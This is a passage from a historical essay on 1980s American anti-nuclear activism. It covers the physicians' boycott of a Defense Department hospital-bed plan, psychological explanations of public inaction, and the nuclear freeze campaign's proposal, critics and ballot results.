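Physicians could also refuse to take part in a Defense Department plan, the Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System. The department's own hospitals had 18,000 beds, and it wanted civilian hospitals to promise another 50,000 for American soldiers wounded in a large war overseas. *The Hospital Response* (Coleman, 1982), a Catholic moral theologian's study of the plan, quotes the standard contract. Each hospital would set aside 50 to 80 beds if the president declared an emergency, would charge its regular rates, and would take part in a yearly exercise.

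PSR urged hospitals not to take part. It suspected that the department was really preparing for casualties from a "limited" nuclear war, and that hospitals that signed would help persuade the public that doctors could cope with one. Cambridge City Hospital declined in November 1981 because, a member of its planning board said, taking part "could be interpreted as pro-nuclear" (Baughman, 1981, *Hospital Rejects War Injury Plan*). In California, Queen of the Valley Hospital in Napa and Mary's Help Hospital in Daly City withdrew earlier promises to join, and the Sisters of Mercy of Burlingame told their hospitals not to sign. The University of California also kept its five main hospitals out, but its officials cited privacy law and their existing emergency programmes.

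The department's own statements added to the suspicion. In May 1981 John Moxley, the assistant secretary for health affairs, wrote that a conventional war overseas was most likely but that it could escalate to a tactical nuclear exchange, and that "planning must, of course, consider that possibility". The following January the plan's deputy director wrote that it did not assume any nuclear casualties. PSR also pointed to the size of the scheme. It calculated that the military could already find 112,000 beds in an emergency, and that 50,000 more would give it room for more than all the American casualties of the Vietnam War, which PSR put at 153,000. AUSA's *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care*, a statement from the association that supports the US Army, replies that the Arab-Israeli war and new conventional weapons had led planners to expect very heavy losses in the first days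 of a European war. The large number of beds therefore shows that they expected a large war, but not necessarily a nuclear one.

The American Hospital Association accused the doctors of putting politics ahead of wounded soldiers. Its president, Alexander McMahon, said he could not understand how anyone believed that refusing beds would deter nuclear war. The association and the American Medical Association both backed the plan. In March 1982 the Defense Department reported that 433 hospitals had promised nearly 36,000 beds, according to Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1982). The plan had therefore reached nearly three-quarters of its target despite the boycott.

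The boycott is the weakest application of the physicians' argument. The physicians had shown that medicine could not cope with a nuclear attack on American cities. But doctors could treat a soldier shot in Germany and flown home to an intact hospital. Refusing him a bed in advance makes sense only if a conventional war would probably turn nuclear and having the beds would make leaders more willing to start one. The first belief was common and reasonable at the time. The second is hard to believe, since a government willing to risk nuclear war in Europe would hardly be deterred by a shortage of hospital beds.

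### What was left to hope for

The physicians told people that neither a shelter nor a doctor would save them. For anyone who believed this, the response efficacy of everything a household could do for itself fell to nearly zero. The physicians intended this effect because they thought that people who expected to survive would tolerate policies that made war more likely. The Harvard telegram had criticized a political climate that "increasingly presents nuclear war as a 'rational' possibility".

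The physicians offered political action to prevent nuclear war instead of protection from it. Berinstein reported in *Caldicott Says Local Activism Could Counter Nuclear Threat* that Caldicott told an overflow crowd in January 1982 that only grass-roots activism could stop the threat. Muller said that people "must stand up and reject" nuclear weapons. He wanted them to openly acknowledge a fear they had buried, and compared those who denied the danger to heart patients who insist that their chest pain is indigestion. He pointed out that if the chance of a nuclear war were 1% a year, a student with 50 years to live would face a 40% chance of seeing one.

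The doctors' account of the casualties drew on Hiroshima, burn wards and pages of arithmetic, but they had mostly their own conviction to support the claim that ordinary people could prevent a war. Their one precedent came from the early 1960s, when PSR doctors helped collect baby teeth that turned out to contain strontium-90 from nuclear tests. In *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?*, Hodgkin (2025) credits that evidence and PSR's advocacy with a role in President Kennedy's decision to sign the 1963 treaty banning tests above ground. Hodgkin sits on PSR's board, but the claim is modest. A story like that would have given an audience some reason to think that pressure works, which another description of burns could not do.

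Speakers could also easily leave out the second half, which told the audience what to do. Caldicott meant PSR to remain the educational arm of her movement while a separate group, the Women's Party for Survival, lobbied Congress. A speaker who gave only the medical facts left the audience with an enormous threat and nothing to do about it, and Witte's model predicts that people in that position respond with denial and avoidance. Some in the movement came to think that this was happening. *Scared stiff* (1986), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, advised peace activists on how to avoid numbing their listeners, and recommended anger, love, hope and action. Physicians for Civil Defense similarly complains, from the other side of the debate, that PSR taught Americans that "resistance is futile". It also blames PSR for destroying the civil defence programme, but this overstates PSR's influence,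 since Congress had never wanted to pay for the programme. If the later meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues is a guide, a talk without the second half probably persuaded fewer people than a full one, but did no worse than no talk at all.

Doctors in the audience were better placed to act than everyone else. They could sign an open letter, teach a course, speak to patients or argue against the hospital plan at the next staff meeting. These acts were small, but they fit into a physician's ordinary work, and other doctors would notice them.

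### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Physicians' groups still make the case in much the same words. In *Countering the Fallacy of a "Bomb Shelter"* (2026), Gould, a former president of PSR, writes that shelters never offered anywhere to hide and that medicine could not cope with a thermonuclear war "between major nuclear powers". Limiting the claim about medicine to such a war makes it easier to defend than the slogans of 1980.

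Physicians now rely more on the threat of famine than on the shortage of hospital beds to make their case. *Health Professionals Speak Out against the New Nuclear Arms Race* (Lin, 2025) describes an editorial that more than 120 medical journals published. According to the editorial, a war with 250 weapons could kill 120 million people outright and put two billion at risk of famine by disrupting the climate, and a large war between the United States and Russia might kill five or six billion. If those estimates are right, they answer the argument for digging trenches better than the shortage of burn beds did, because a family that survives the fallout would still need food for years afterwards. Physicians for Civil Defense replies that nuclear winter was "debunked and discredited long ago", but the source it cites is a lecture by the novelist Michael Crichton.

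Some claims are still overstated. Lin writes that the bomb instantly killed 90% of Hiroshima's health professionals, but by the College's count it killed 43% of the doctors outright, and a figure of about 90% fits only if one counts nurses who were injured as well as those who died. In May 2025 the World Health Organization's member states voted to have the organization update its Cold War reports on the health effects of nuclear war by 2029. New York City's health department has been doing some of the planning that was called meaningless at the Harvard symposium. In 2024 it ran workshops on how hospitals should respond if terrorists set off a single improvised nuclear device and the rest of the country could still send help.

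## Two explanations of why most people did nothing

The physicians told Americans that political action was their only protection against nuclear war, but most did not write to Congress, sign a petition, or join or give money to an antinuclear group. This puzzled campaigners, because most people already accepted that a nuclear war would probably kill them.

The social psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies of how Americans responded to the threat. She opened with a story in which a friend with cancer stands for the average American citizen and the cancer stands for nuclear war. The friend believed she had one chance in three of dying from it and could do nothing to change the odds. She said she was afraid if anyone asked, but otherwise she seldom thought about it, joined no organisation and went on with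 her normal life. Some people called her brave, and others said she was denying reality.

### One chance in three

Fiske got the figure of one in three by combining two answers. Respondents in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at a third, on average, and about 70% of Americans told Gallup that their own chances of surviving one were poor. If "poor" means close to zero, the chance of dying in a nuclear war is also about a third. (A sample in Chicago put the chance of war at a half, which would make it one in two.)

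These numbers were people's guesses about something they rarely thought about, whereas a doctor's estimate would rest on what happened to other patients. The average American also told pollsters that a nuclear war within ten years was fairly unlikely. The two answers are compatible, since a risk of 1% a year, which the cardiologist James Muller used in his warnings, comes to about 10% over ten years and a third over 40. But a danger spread over 40 years gives people much less reason to rearrange their lives this month than a tumour does, so the comparison with cancer is looser.

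### Numbness

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought people had stopped feeling the danger. He called this psychic numbing, which he defined in a 2022 interview with Public Seminar as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". The idea came from his work with survivors of Hiroshima. Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the bomb fell, remembered being "stunned by indescribable and undistinguishable feelings" that she could not express, according to *Life after the atomic bomb*. Lifton noticed something similar in himself when, within days of starting his interviews, the same horrors affected him less.

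Lifton said in Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* that numbing cannot be pure denial, because part of the mind still recognises that a nuclear holocaust is possible. A numb person could therefore tell a pollster that a nuclear war would kill her while feeling very little. This makes the theory fit the surveys but also makes it hard to test. Thurlow had lived through a nuclear attack, whereas most Americans had only heard about one. To say that they were numb in the same sense as she was, Lifton had to assume that imagining the bomb was terrible enough to make the mind shut down.

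Lifton also blamed officials and experts for keeping people calm. *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* (Lifton, 1987) lists illusions about nuclear war that he and Richard Falk had described in a 1982 book, *Indefensible Weapons*, including the beliefs that leaders could keep a nuclear war limited, that evacuation plans would work, that shelters would save people and that the country would recover. Lifton's best evidence of official intent is a 1956 report by a panel that the National Security Council and the civil defence administration had set up. The panel warned that stressing annihilation would make the majority want to avoid nuclear war "no matter what the cost". It recommended calm local discussions with fewer images of disaster, though little came of the idea. The panel did want to calm people, but it expected fear to turn them against risky policies, which is close to the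 opposite of making them numb.

Joanna Macy, a scholar of Buddhism who had worked for the State Department and the Peace Corps, thought the hidden feeling was despair. Macy (1979), in New Age magazine, argued that people hid it from themselves and from one another, and that activists mistook the result for apathy. According to Schroering's *Joanna Macy*, Macy reasoned that people pretend not to care because that is easier than facing the end of humanity, and that admitting the fear honestly can move them to act. She based workshops in "despair and empowerment" on this idea, where people shared their dread with one another. Work That Reconnects' *From Despair to Empowerment* describes a mixture of counselling methods, ritual, laughter and tears. Yoga Journal's *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (1985) recounts an evening with her that ended with everyone dancing.

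Macy published a handbook for workshop leaders in 1983, and a support network called Interhelp grew among these leaders. By 1984 she and the people she had trained had reached more than 30,000 participants in the United States, Europe and South Asia, according to Woman of Power (1984). Most participants were already at least slightly active against nuclear weapons, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about people who did nothing.

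### "Scared stiff"

Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti used the idea of numbness to advise campaigners in a 1986 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Sandman, a journalism professor at Rutgers University, had spent a sabbatical in 1983 and 1984 working on communication for the freeze movement.

Sandman and Valenti attributed inaction to numbness after ruling out apathy and terror. They ruled out apathy because polls showed that Americans knew how grave the threat was, and paralysing terror because inactive adults reported little fear. They concluded that these people were "actively working at not caring", and that the effort left them too drained to do anything else. But people can know about a danger without caring much about it, as is true of most people and most of the world's dangers. Sandman and Valenti also treated low reported fear as a sign of buried fear, when these people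 may simply not have been very afraid.

Sandman and Valenti then asked how a frightening talk affects a numb audience. They acknowledged that psychologists were coming to agree that the scariest messages persuade best. But in almost all the experiments, researchers had tried to make unworried people care about things like smoking or seat belts, and had frightened them only moderately. With anxious audiences, milder messages worked as well as strong ones and sometimes better. In Sandman and Valenti's analogy, graphic images of a fire may persuade a family to buy a smoke alarm, but they don't help someone whose house is already burning. If that person denies there is a fire, more talk of flames will only deepen the denial.

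Sandman and Valenti expected talks like Helen Caldicott's to encourage committed activists, rouse the apathetic and make numb people more numb. The activists who praised such talks had never been numb, so their testimony could not show how the talks affected people who were. Sandman and Valenti called their prediction "our wager" and had no experiment to support it. If they were right, a talk's value depends on its audience, and they believed that few people were still apathetic by 1985. Later experiments give little sign that frightening messages backfire, but they also rarely involve people who are already terrified.

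One of their stories supports a different explanation. Jane Wales, the executive director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, said she knew the time for the "bombing run" had passed when a listener interrupted it to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" That listener doesn't sound numb, having understood the threat, stayed in the room and asked for advice that the talk had left out.

### Anger, love, hope and action

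Anger and love were two of the four things Sandman and Valenti recommended in place of horror. They argued that anger at the people responsible for the arms race would direct attention outward and release energy that fear and guilt had tied up, and that love would give people somebody to fight for. They based the case for anger partly on a study of peace activists in the early 1960s, whose most characteristic emotions were fear and anger, so the study supports fear about as well. They based the case for love partly on an experiment in which threats to listeners' families worked better than threats to the listeners themselves, though they admitted that the experiment used fear to promote fallout shelters.

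Hope is the best supported of the four, and it depends least on people having been numb. Sandman and Valenti used the word for a loose set of beliefs, including optimism, a sense of control and confidence in the proposed solution. This overlaps heavily with what psychologists call efficacy. They thought the freeze attracted millions of new activists in 1982 because it offered credible hope, and that many had drifted away by 1985 because it no longer did. They also wanted campaigners, who had spent so much effort describing the end of the world, to describe a plausible world without nuclear weapons.

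Action came last on the list but was supposed to start the process. People who have done something look for reasons why it was right. This idea came from the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Petition circulators had noticed, for instance, that people were more likely to read a leaflet after signing than before. A good first step should be easy and something people know how to do. It should be public, because a private act is easy to disown, and it should feel effective, with an early success that is "not too sadly disproportionate to the nuclear threat". Campaigners should then offer moderately difficult steps, and never make newcomers feel that they know or care too little to belong.

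These requirements conflict, since the easiest acts usually look the least effective. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, describes an example from October 1983, when the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote about nuclear winter for Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Sagan warned readers against "denial", then told them that smoke and dust from a war could darken the sky and lower temperatures to −25°C, and that neither a home shelter nor a flight to New Zealand would save them. A box headed "Something you can do" suggested writing to Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and Parade would deliver the letters. Powell finds a "striking dissonance" between the problem and the remedy. Writing a letter was easy, but nobody else would see it, and a reader who had just learned that the world might freeze was unlikely to think it was enough.

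### Powerlessness

Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, thought that ordinary people's inaction on nuclear weapons might need no special explanation. Most people pay little attention to politics and do little beyond voting, if they vote at all, so their inaction was normal political behaviour. Fiske called the gap between their beliefs and actions "not at all surprising" by the standards of other political issues. People also had no evidence that anything they did would matter. If they were right about that, Fiske argued, it was not irrational to stay calm and do nothing.

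Fiske suspected that researchers were showing the false consensus bias, in which people overestimate how many others share their attitudes. A researcher who gives up her weekends to oppose the arms race may find it hard to believe that other people aren't secretly upset about it. Therapists did report patients with deep nuclear fears, but some of those patients had chosen a therapist known to be a peace activist. Fiske granted that nobody could say whether the therapists' interviews revealed something about those patients or about everyone. Finding out would take equally deep interviews with a representative sample, and as far as she knew, no one had done them.

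Sandman had set a stricter standard of rationality. He told Jones (1984), in *Nukes, the Freeze, and Public Opinion*, that there were three rational responses to the belief that a nuclear war would probably kill you: drop everything and work against it, find some way to escape, or enjoy the time left. (Believers in deterrence should be working hard for more weapons.) He did not include saving for your children's college education. Caldicott had similarly asked why parents should make sure their children clean their teeth if the children are not going to survive. But a family with one chance in three of dying has two chances in three of surviving, and the children would then need both healthy teeth and money for college. Unless war is nearly certain, carrying on with normal life is sensible, at least for anyone who cannot make war less likely.

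The two explanations are closer than this dispute suggests. Sandman told Jones he had a hunch that activists differed from inactive people in their sense of efficacy, not their values, though he called his ideas "only speculations". He thought powerlessness caused the numbness. He cited a study of people living near Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had an accident in 1979. Those who felt unable to move away were more inclined to believe that reopening the plant would be safe. Sandman reasoned that people who can't escape a danger try not to see it. Yet the public still rated nuclear war as a terrible danger. It thought about other things without convincing itself that such a war was survivable.

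People can fail to act without any buried terror. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *WHY DOESNT EVERYONE WORK TO PREVENT NUCLEAR-WAR*, traced inaction to the sense that individual action does not matter. They added that people who think acting and not acting lead to the same result may also fail to recognise real threats. Such people have little reason to study a danger they think they cannot change, and to others they look much like people who are numb.

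### What one person's effort is worth

Invented numbers make the argument easier to judge. Suppose a million people each give the freeze campaign one evening a week for five years, and together lower the lifetime chance of nuclear war from 33% to 30%. That would be an enormous achievement, but each campaigner's equal share of the reduction would be three chances in 100 million.

If a war would certainly kill her, her 250 evenings have reduced her own chance of dying by that amount. If she values her life at $1 million, that reduction is worth three cents to her. Had the campaign removed the danger altogether, her contribution would have been worth 33 cents to her. She would also get nearly all the benefit of everyone else's work if she stayed at home. By this reasoning, it was quite reasonable for most people to do nothing, even if they believed in the campaign.

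But a war would kill other people too. FEMA's planners expected about 139 million American deaths if nobody evacuated. A three-in-100-million chance of preventing those deaths would save about four lives in expectation, or one for every 60 evenings she volunteers. Few volunteers do that much good, and the figure leaves out the rest of the world and everyone not yet born. Most evenings would change nothing and a few might tip a vote in Congress, but she cannot know in advance which ones, so the estimate still holds. Someone who cares about strangers therefore has a strong reason to act, even though a self-interested person could reasonably do nothing.

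Fiske anticipated this reply and warned against confusing the size of the event with "the realistic possibility of affecting its occurrence". Her warning is fair, because the calculation depends entirely on the three percentage points, which are made up. Some foreign policy scholars thought public opinion hardly influenced policy. If the true effect were a thousand times smaller, a campaigner would need to work for 60,000 evenings to save one life, and she could do more good at the local hospital. By the same calculation, her work could also have caused deaths if a freeze would have weakened deterrence and made war more likely, as its opponents feared. Sandman told Jones that about once a month he woke in a cold sweat, wondering whether he was on the wrong side.

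There are also reasons to act that do not depend on how much one person can change the outcome. Hofstadter's essays on the failure to prevent nuclear war, in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), explored "superrationality", the idea that people who reason alike should expect to reach the same decision, so each should choose as if choosing for all of them. This helps only if many others do reason the same way. Some people act because they think it is their duty. In a survey of 140 adults, *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior* found that a sense of moral responsibility distinguished peace activists from inactive people, as did a belief that their tactics worked.

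### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations predict that people would report little worry, so low reported worry is not evidence for one over the other. If people were numb, patient interviewers should find distress that a telephone poll misses, but if people felt powerless, interviewers should find little more than the concern people admit to when asked.

Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman's study of high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984, which Powell describes, suggests that neither explanation fits everyone. It found that students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while those who expected annihilation and doubted that humanity would survive were less so. The two attitudes were unrelated, so despair was not just stronger worry. Macy might have expected people who admitted despair to be readier to act.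 These students were not, though answering a questionnaire is very different from attending one of her workshops. The despairing students were also more likely to feel worthless and dissatisfied with life, so their despair about nuclear war may have been part of a more general unhappiness.

The two explanations also imply different effects of trying to frighten people. If people are numb, a more horrifying talk should make them avoid the subject, resent the speaker or do even less than before. If they feel powerless, the same talk should get their attention for a while but change little. Some of them should act once someone offers a believable way to influence the government, whether or not they are frightened.

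Sandman, Valenti and Fiske all advised campaigners to offer people a feasible action that might work, so if this succeeded, it would not show whose explanation was right. But Sandman and Valenti wanted campaigners to use less horror, while Fiske wanted them to keep nuclear war on people's minds and accepted that this would probably increase their worry. A speaker who agreed with Fiske could still describe the burn wards, as long as the audience also learned what they could do.

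## What the freeze campaign asked people to do

Freeze campaigners had an answer for the listener who interrupted the "bombing run" to ask what people could do. They asked people to sign a petition, vote for a resolution and write to Congress in support of one demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union stop adding to their nuclear arsenals.

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the demand, had been giving talks to peace groups since 1975. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she thought the groups needed to unite behind achievable goals, and in mid-1979 she proposed a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad. She had dropped the second goal by December, when she spoke to the coalition Mobilization for Survival. The coalition already wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg told its members that if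 they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

### What would stop

Forsberg's institute and three religious peace groups published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. She gave more detail in Scientific American in November 1982. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* draws on both to list what the two countries would have to stop doing:

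- producing plutonium and uranium-235 for weapons
- testing nuclear weapons and assembling new warheads
- testing, producing and deploying missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads
- adding aircraft designed mainly to carry nuclear weapons

Both sides could repair the weapons they had and replace worn-out ones with the same type. They could build new submarines only to replace old ones, and only with existing missiles on board. They would negotiate reductions later.

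Forsberg made the demand mutual partly because she wanted majority support. Many Americans distrusted the Soviet Union, and under her proposal the United States would not have to stop unless Moscow did too. She also thought the two arsenals were about equal, so neither country would be left behind if both stopped at the same time. She thought it was urgent to stop soon because the next generation of missiles would be accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. A government that could lose its missiles in the first half hour of a war has a reason to fire them first. Feiveson and von Hippel (1983), in *The Nuclear Freeze*, quote a 1980 report in which President Carter told Congress that the Soviet Union might respond to such weapons by preparing to launch its own missiles as soon as it had warning of an attack, in which case a false alarm could start a war.

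Campaigners said that each side could check most of the freeze with the satellites it already used to watch the other, plus some inspections on the ground. They also argued that a complete halt is easier to check than a limit. SALT II set ceilings on particular kinds of weapon, so negotiators had to agree on which weapons counted toward each ceiling. The Soviet Union flew the same types of aircraft as bombers and as reconnaissance planes, and the two sides argued over whether one Soviet bomber, the Backfire, was a heavy bomber. If all production had to stop, any new missile leaving a factory would be a violation, and nobody would have to count. A small secret factory might escape notice, but each side already had some 20,000 to 30,000 warheads. If the Soviet Union secretly made 100 more every year, its arsenal would grow by only 3 to 5% in a decade.

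The freeze was also easy for anyone to understand, because it meant "both sides stop now". To have an opinion on SALT II, a voter had to learn about launchers, multiple warheads and ceilings within ceilings. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) is by an activist who was jailed for protests at a weapons laboratory and was wary of the freeze at the time. He came to think that the freeze's wording was a large part of its strength, and that even the word "freeze" helped, because it suggested cooling something down before it got out of control.

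Disarmament groups still use the freeze campaign's wording. The Arms Control Association (2025) published a call for a "mutual and verifiable halt" by "the United States and other nuclear-armed states". Nine states now have nuclear weapons, so a mutual halt is much harder to achieve than it was in 1980.

### Too vague, too helpful to Moscow, or too modest

The campaign never issued an authoritative, detailed text. The resolution that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced in March 1982 left the difficult details to the American and Soviet governments, which were to "decide when and how" to freeze. Many fighter planes could carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs, for instance, and it was unclear whether a freeze would let countries keep building them. Most warheads also contained tritium, half of which decays every 12 years, so both sides would have to keep some reactors running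 to maintain their existing weapons. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) accused campaigners of offering "a dishonest vision of easy arms control".

The Federation of American Scientists (1982), which supported the freeze, published a chart of how to verify each part of it. For the difficult cases, it suggested stopping everything except where negotiators could find no way to do so or where trying would hopelessly complicate the agreement. The rule is sensible, but accepting it means granting much of the critics' point, because negotiators would then have to argue about the exceptions. A contributor to the Federation's discussion added that each side might have many tons of plutonium and uranium in stock, perhaps tens of tons, and could make new warheads from it even if production stopped. Forsberg's freeze would also ban making the warheads,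 but the Reagan administration thought that even very intrusive inspection could not reliably detect people assembling them. The critics were probably right that a complete freeze would take years to negotiate, because it covered more than the missile factories and other sites that satellites could watch.

The administration's main objection was that a freeze would favour Moscow. Reagan said the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", and the Heritage Foundation supported him with a count of 2,387 Soviet launchers for long-range and submarine missiles against 1,572 American ones, and 835 Soviet bombers against 376. Its bomber figures included medium-range aircraft, while freeze supporters counted only intercontinental bombers and found the United States well ahead. Heritage also acknowledged that the United States had more warheads, about 9,000 to 7,500. None of these leads mattered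 much as long as each side could still retaliate after an attack.

The objection is stronger in Europe's case. The Soviet Union had about 600 medium-range missiles that could reach American allies, and the United States had nothing comparable there. A freeze in 1982 would have cancelled the Pershing II and cruise missiles while leaving the Soviet ones in place. Supporters replied that Europe's security depended on the overall balance between the superpowers. That may be true, but it was a poor answer to anyone who wanted the Soviet missiles removed, because a freeze would have cancelled the new missiles NATO was offering to trade for them.

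Critics also pointed out that Forsberg's freeze put no limits on Soviet air defences or submarine hunting, so ageing American bombers and submarines might become easier to destroy. Supporters said that spare parts would keep the existing forces going for decades, citing the B-52 bomber. The Air Force does still fly the B-52, but even a well-maintained old bomber may be unable to get past new defences. The House of Representatives later added air defences to its version of the freeze, which made the proposal more balanced but even harder to verify.

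In November 1982 Reagan told a press conference that "foreign agents" had helped "instigate" the campaign. According to Wittner, he cited two Reader's Digest articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that FBI and CIA officials had found no evidence of Soviet control, and an FBI report that became public the following March supported him. Soviet leaders did praise the freeze, and they proposed a version of it at the United Nations in October 1983. Opponents saw this as proof that a freeze would benefit Moscow. But a mutual freeze needed Moscow's agreement, so Soviet support also made the proposal more plausible.

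Other critics thought the freeze asked for too little. Some activists wanted abolition, and believed that the United States should disarm first because it had created nuclear weapons. Supporters of Reagan's proposals also complained that a freeze would leave every existing weapon in place. The Christian Science Monitor's *The best point about the freeze* argues that the type of weapon matters more than the number. The superpowers had more than 15,000 strategic warheads between them, and a few thousand more or fewer would hardly affect the chance of war, but stopping new missiles designed to destroy other missiles might reduce it. This is the best strategic argument for the freeze, but it would also justify banning only a few especially dangerous weapons, which would have been easier to negotiate.

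### Kehler's ballot question

Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, planned to win over the peace groups first, then large national organisations, then the general public, and only then to enter electoral politics. Randy Kehler started with the voters. He had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft and, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette, helped found the Traprock Peace Center in Deerfield, Massachusetts, in 1979. PoliticsOutdoors' *Randy Kehler's life* (2024) credits him with the idea of putting the freeze on the ballot. According to Maar, he took the freeze itself from an amendment Hatfield proposed to SALT II, and began organising in January 1980, before Forsberg published her Call. The movement's national leaders were dismayed because an early defeat could have done a lot of harm.

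The question went to voters in three state senate districts. It instructed the local state senator to vote for a resolution asking the president to propose a freeze to the Soviet Union, and asking Congress to spend the savings on civilian needs. These are the official returns, from Massachusetts Election Statistics' *1980*:

| District | Yes | No | Left blank | Yes, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
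| Franklin and Hampshire | 41,190 | 22,665 | 7,885 | 64.5% |
| Berkshire | 33,319 | 22,783 | 12,874 | 59.4% |
| Hampden | 20,570 | 20,195 | 13,408 | 50.5% |
| All three | 95,079 | 65,643 | 34,167 | 59.2% |

The usual figure of 59% is correct for people who answered the question. More than one voter in six left it blank, so the yes votes came to 49% of all ballots. The freeze did best in college towns such as Amherst, where 76% voted yes, but it would have won Franklin and Hampshire counties comfortably even without Amherst and Northampton.

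Wittner writes that the freeze measure won in 59 of 62 towns, but it won in at most 58. Rowe voted against it, as did Springfield and Wilbraham (in Massachusetts Election Statistics' count for Hampden) and Becket (in its count for Berkshire).

Cortright writes that the districts "went for Reagan", and takes the result as a sign of bipartisan appeal. But Polidata's *Election History for Massachusetts* shows that Carter won Berkshire County. Maar writes, more carefully, that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan won. Even this doesn't show that Reagan's voters supported the freeze, because he won much of Massachusetts with well under half the vote. In Berkshire County, Carter and the independent candidate John Anderson together received about 40,000 votes, more than the freeze received in the Berkshire district. Better evidence of Republican support comes from 1982, when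 the freeze won in Montana and North Dakota, which Reagan had carried easily.

### From town meetings to ten states

In March 1981 activists met at Georgetown University to form a national campaign, and they later made Kehler its coordinator. They turned down offers of space from East Coast peace groups and put the headquarters in St. Louis because they wanted to appeal to the political mainstream. Local groups proposed the freeze to city councils, state legislatures and town meetings, the yearly gatherings where residents of small New England towns vote on local business. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for the freeze.

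On June 12 demonstrators filled Central Park in New York under the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". Wittner puts the crowd at nearly a million and Cortright at an estimated one million, but a photo caption in Cortright's article gives about 750,000. Neither historian explains how the crowd was counted, and both sympathise with the movement, so it is safer to give the range. Either figure would make it the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. Campaigners also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations.

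The freeze was on the ballot in ten states that autumn. Wisconsin approved it in September. Massachusetts, eight other states and the District of Columbia voted on similar questions in November (The Harvard Crimson, 1982), and only Arizona voted no. Totals that include local votes differ. The National Academies counts 28 state and local votes that November, of which the freeze won 25. Wittner counts 48 votes, in the ten states, the District and 37 cities and counties, and reports defeats in one state and three localities. He includes Wisconsin and probably more of the small local votes, but by either count the freeze won about 90% of the ballot questions.

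About a third of the American electorate lived in places that voted on the freeze. Common Dreams wrongly says that a third of the electorate "participated in voting", but many people did not vote in the midterm elections.

By 1982 the ballot questions had become easier to agree with. In 1980 voters in western Massachusetts had asked for an immediate halt and for money to go to civilian programmes. The statewide question in Massachusetts Election Statistics' *1982* asked whether the government should "work vigorously to negotiate" a moratorium and reduction "with appropriate verification". In Berkshire County 69% of those who answered said yes, about ten points more than in the Berkshire district two years earlier. The gain may have come from a change of opinion, the milder wording, or both.

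### One volunteer's winter and summer

A hypothetical volunteer in a small Vermont town joins the campaign in the winter of 1981 and takes a petition to her neighbours. She needs enough signatures to put the freeze on the agenda of the town meeting. At first she may not be sure that she can talk to people about nuclear weapons, but after two evenings she has 30 signatures and knows that she can. Collecting them has raised her self-efficacy.

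In March her neighbours debate the freeze at the town meeting and vote for it. She learns the result that evening and sees that a group can agree on something none of its members could have decided alone, which is evidence for collective efficacy. In a small town, one person's part in this can be obvious. Monroe, Massachusetts, approved the freeze by 43 to 41 in 1980, so if she and a friend had persuaded one couple there to vote for it, those two votes would have been the margin. A few days after her own town's meeting, she reads that 158 other Vermont towns have also voted for the freeze.

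A supporter who wrote to her congressman might get a polite reply that committed him to very little, and she couldn't tell whether her letter had any effect. But in August 1982 the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202, so the vote would have been a tie if one member had switched sides. Anyone whose representative was undecided that summer had good reason to think that a pile of letters might matter.

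The campaign found it much harder to provide response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action would reduce the danger. Supporters could see that people would sign, that towns would vote yes and that Congress was listening, but both superpowers were still building missiles. Supporters could not observe whether a freeze would make war less likely, and even the strategists disagreed about it. The campaign followed Sandman and Valenti's later advice rather well by offering an easy first step, an act in front of the neighbours and an early win, although all of its early wins were agreements to ask someone else to act.

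### Who supported it

An Associated Press and NBC poll in April 1982 found 74% in favour of a mutual, verifiable freeze and 18% against. Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 averaged 72% to 20%, almost the same as six polls in 1982. A Newsweek poll in March 1982 found only 60% in favour, and 43% of those surveyed had not heard of the campaign. Those two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a few people must have endorsed the freeze when an interviewer described it, without having heard of the campaign before.

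This support was real but shallow, because pollsters described a freeze that could be verified and would not leave the United States behind, and experts disputed both points. Most people would support an arms agreement that was fair and that nobody could cheat on, but the Heritage Foundation noted that the public had consistently opposed any agreement that left the country in an inferior position. Respondents who said yes to a verifiable freeze may have meant only that they would like one if it existed.

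Organisations also endorsed the freeze, including some that had never taken a position on defence. The endorsers included the National Education Association, the American Nurses Association, the U.S. Conference of Mayors and the Young Women's Christian Association. Twenty-five national unions and the main labour federation, the AFL-CIO, supported it, although unions had been rather hawkish during the Cold War. By November 1983 more than 370 city councils had endorsed it.

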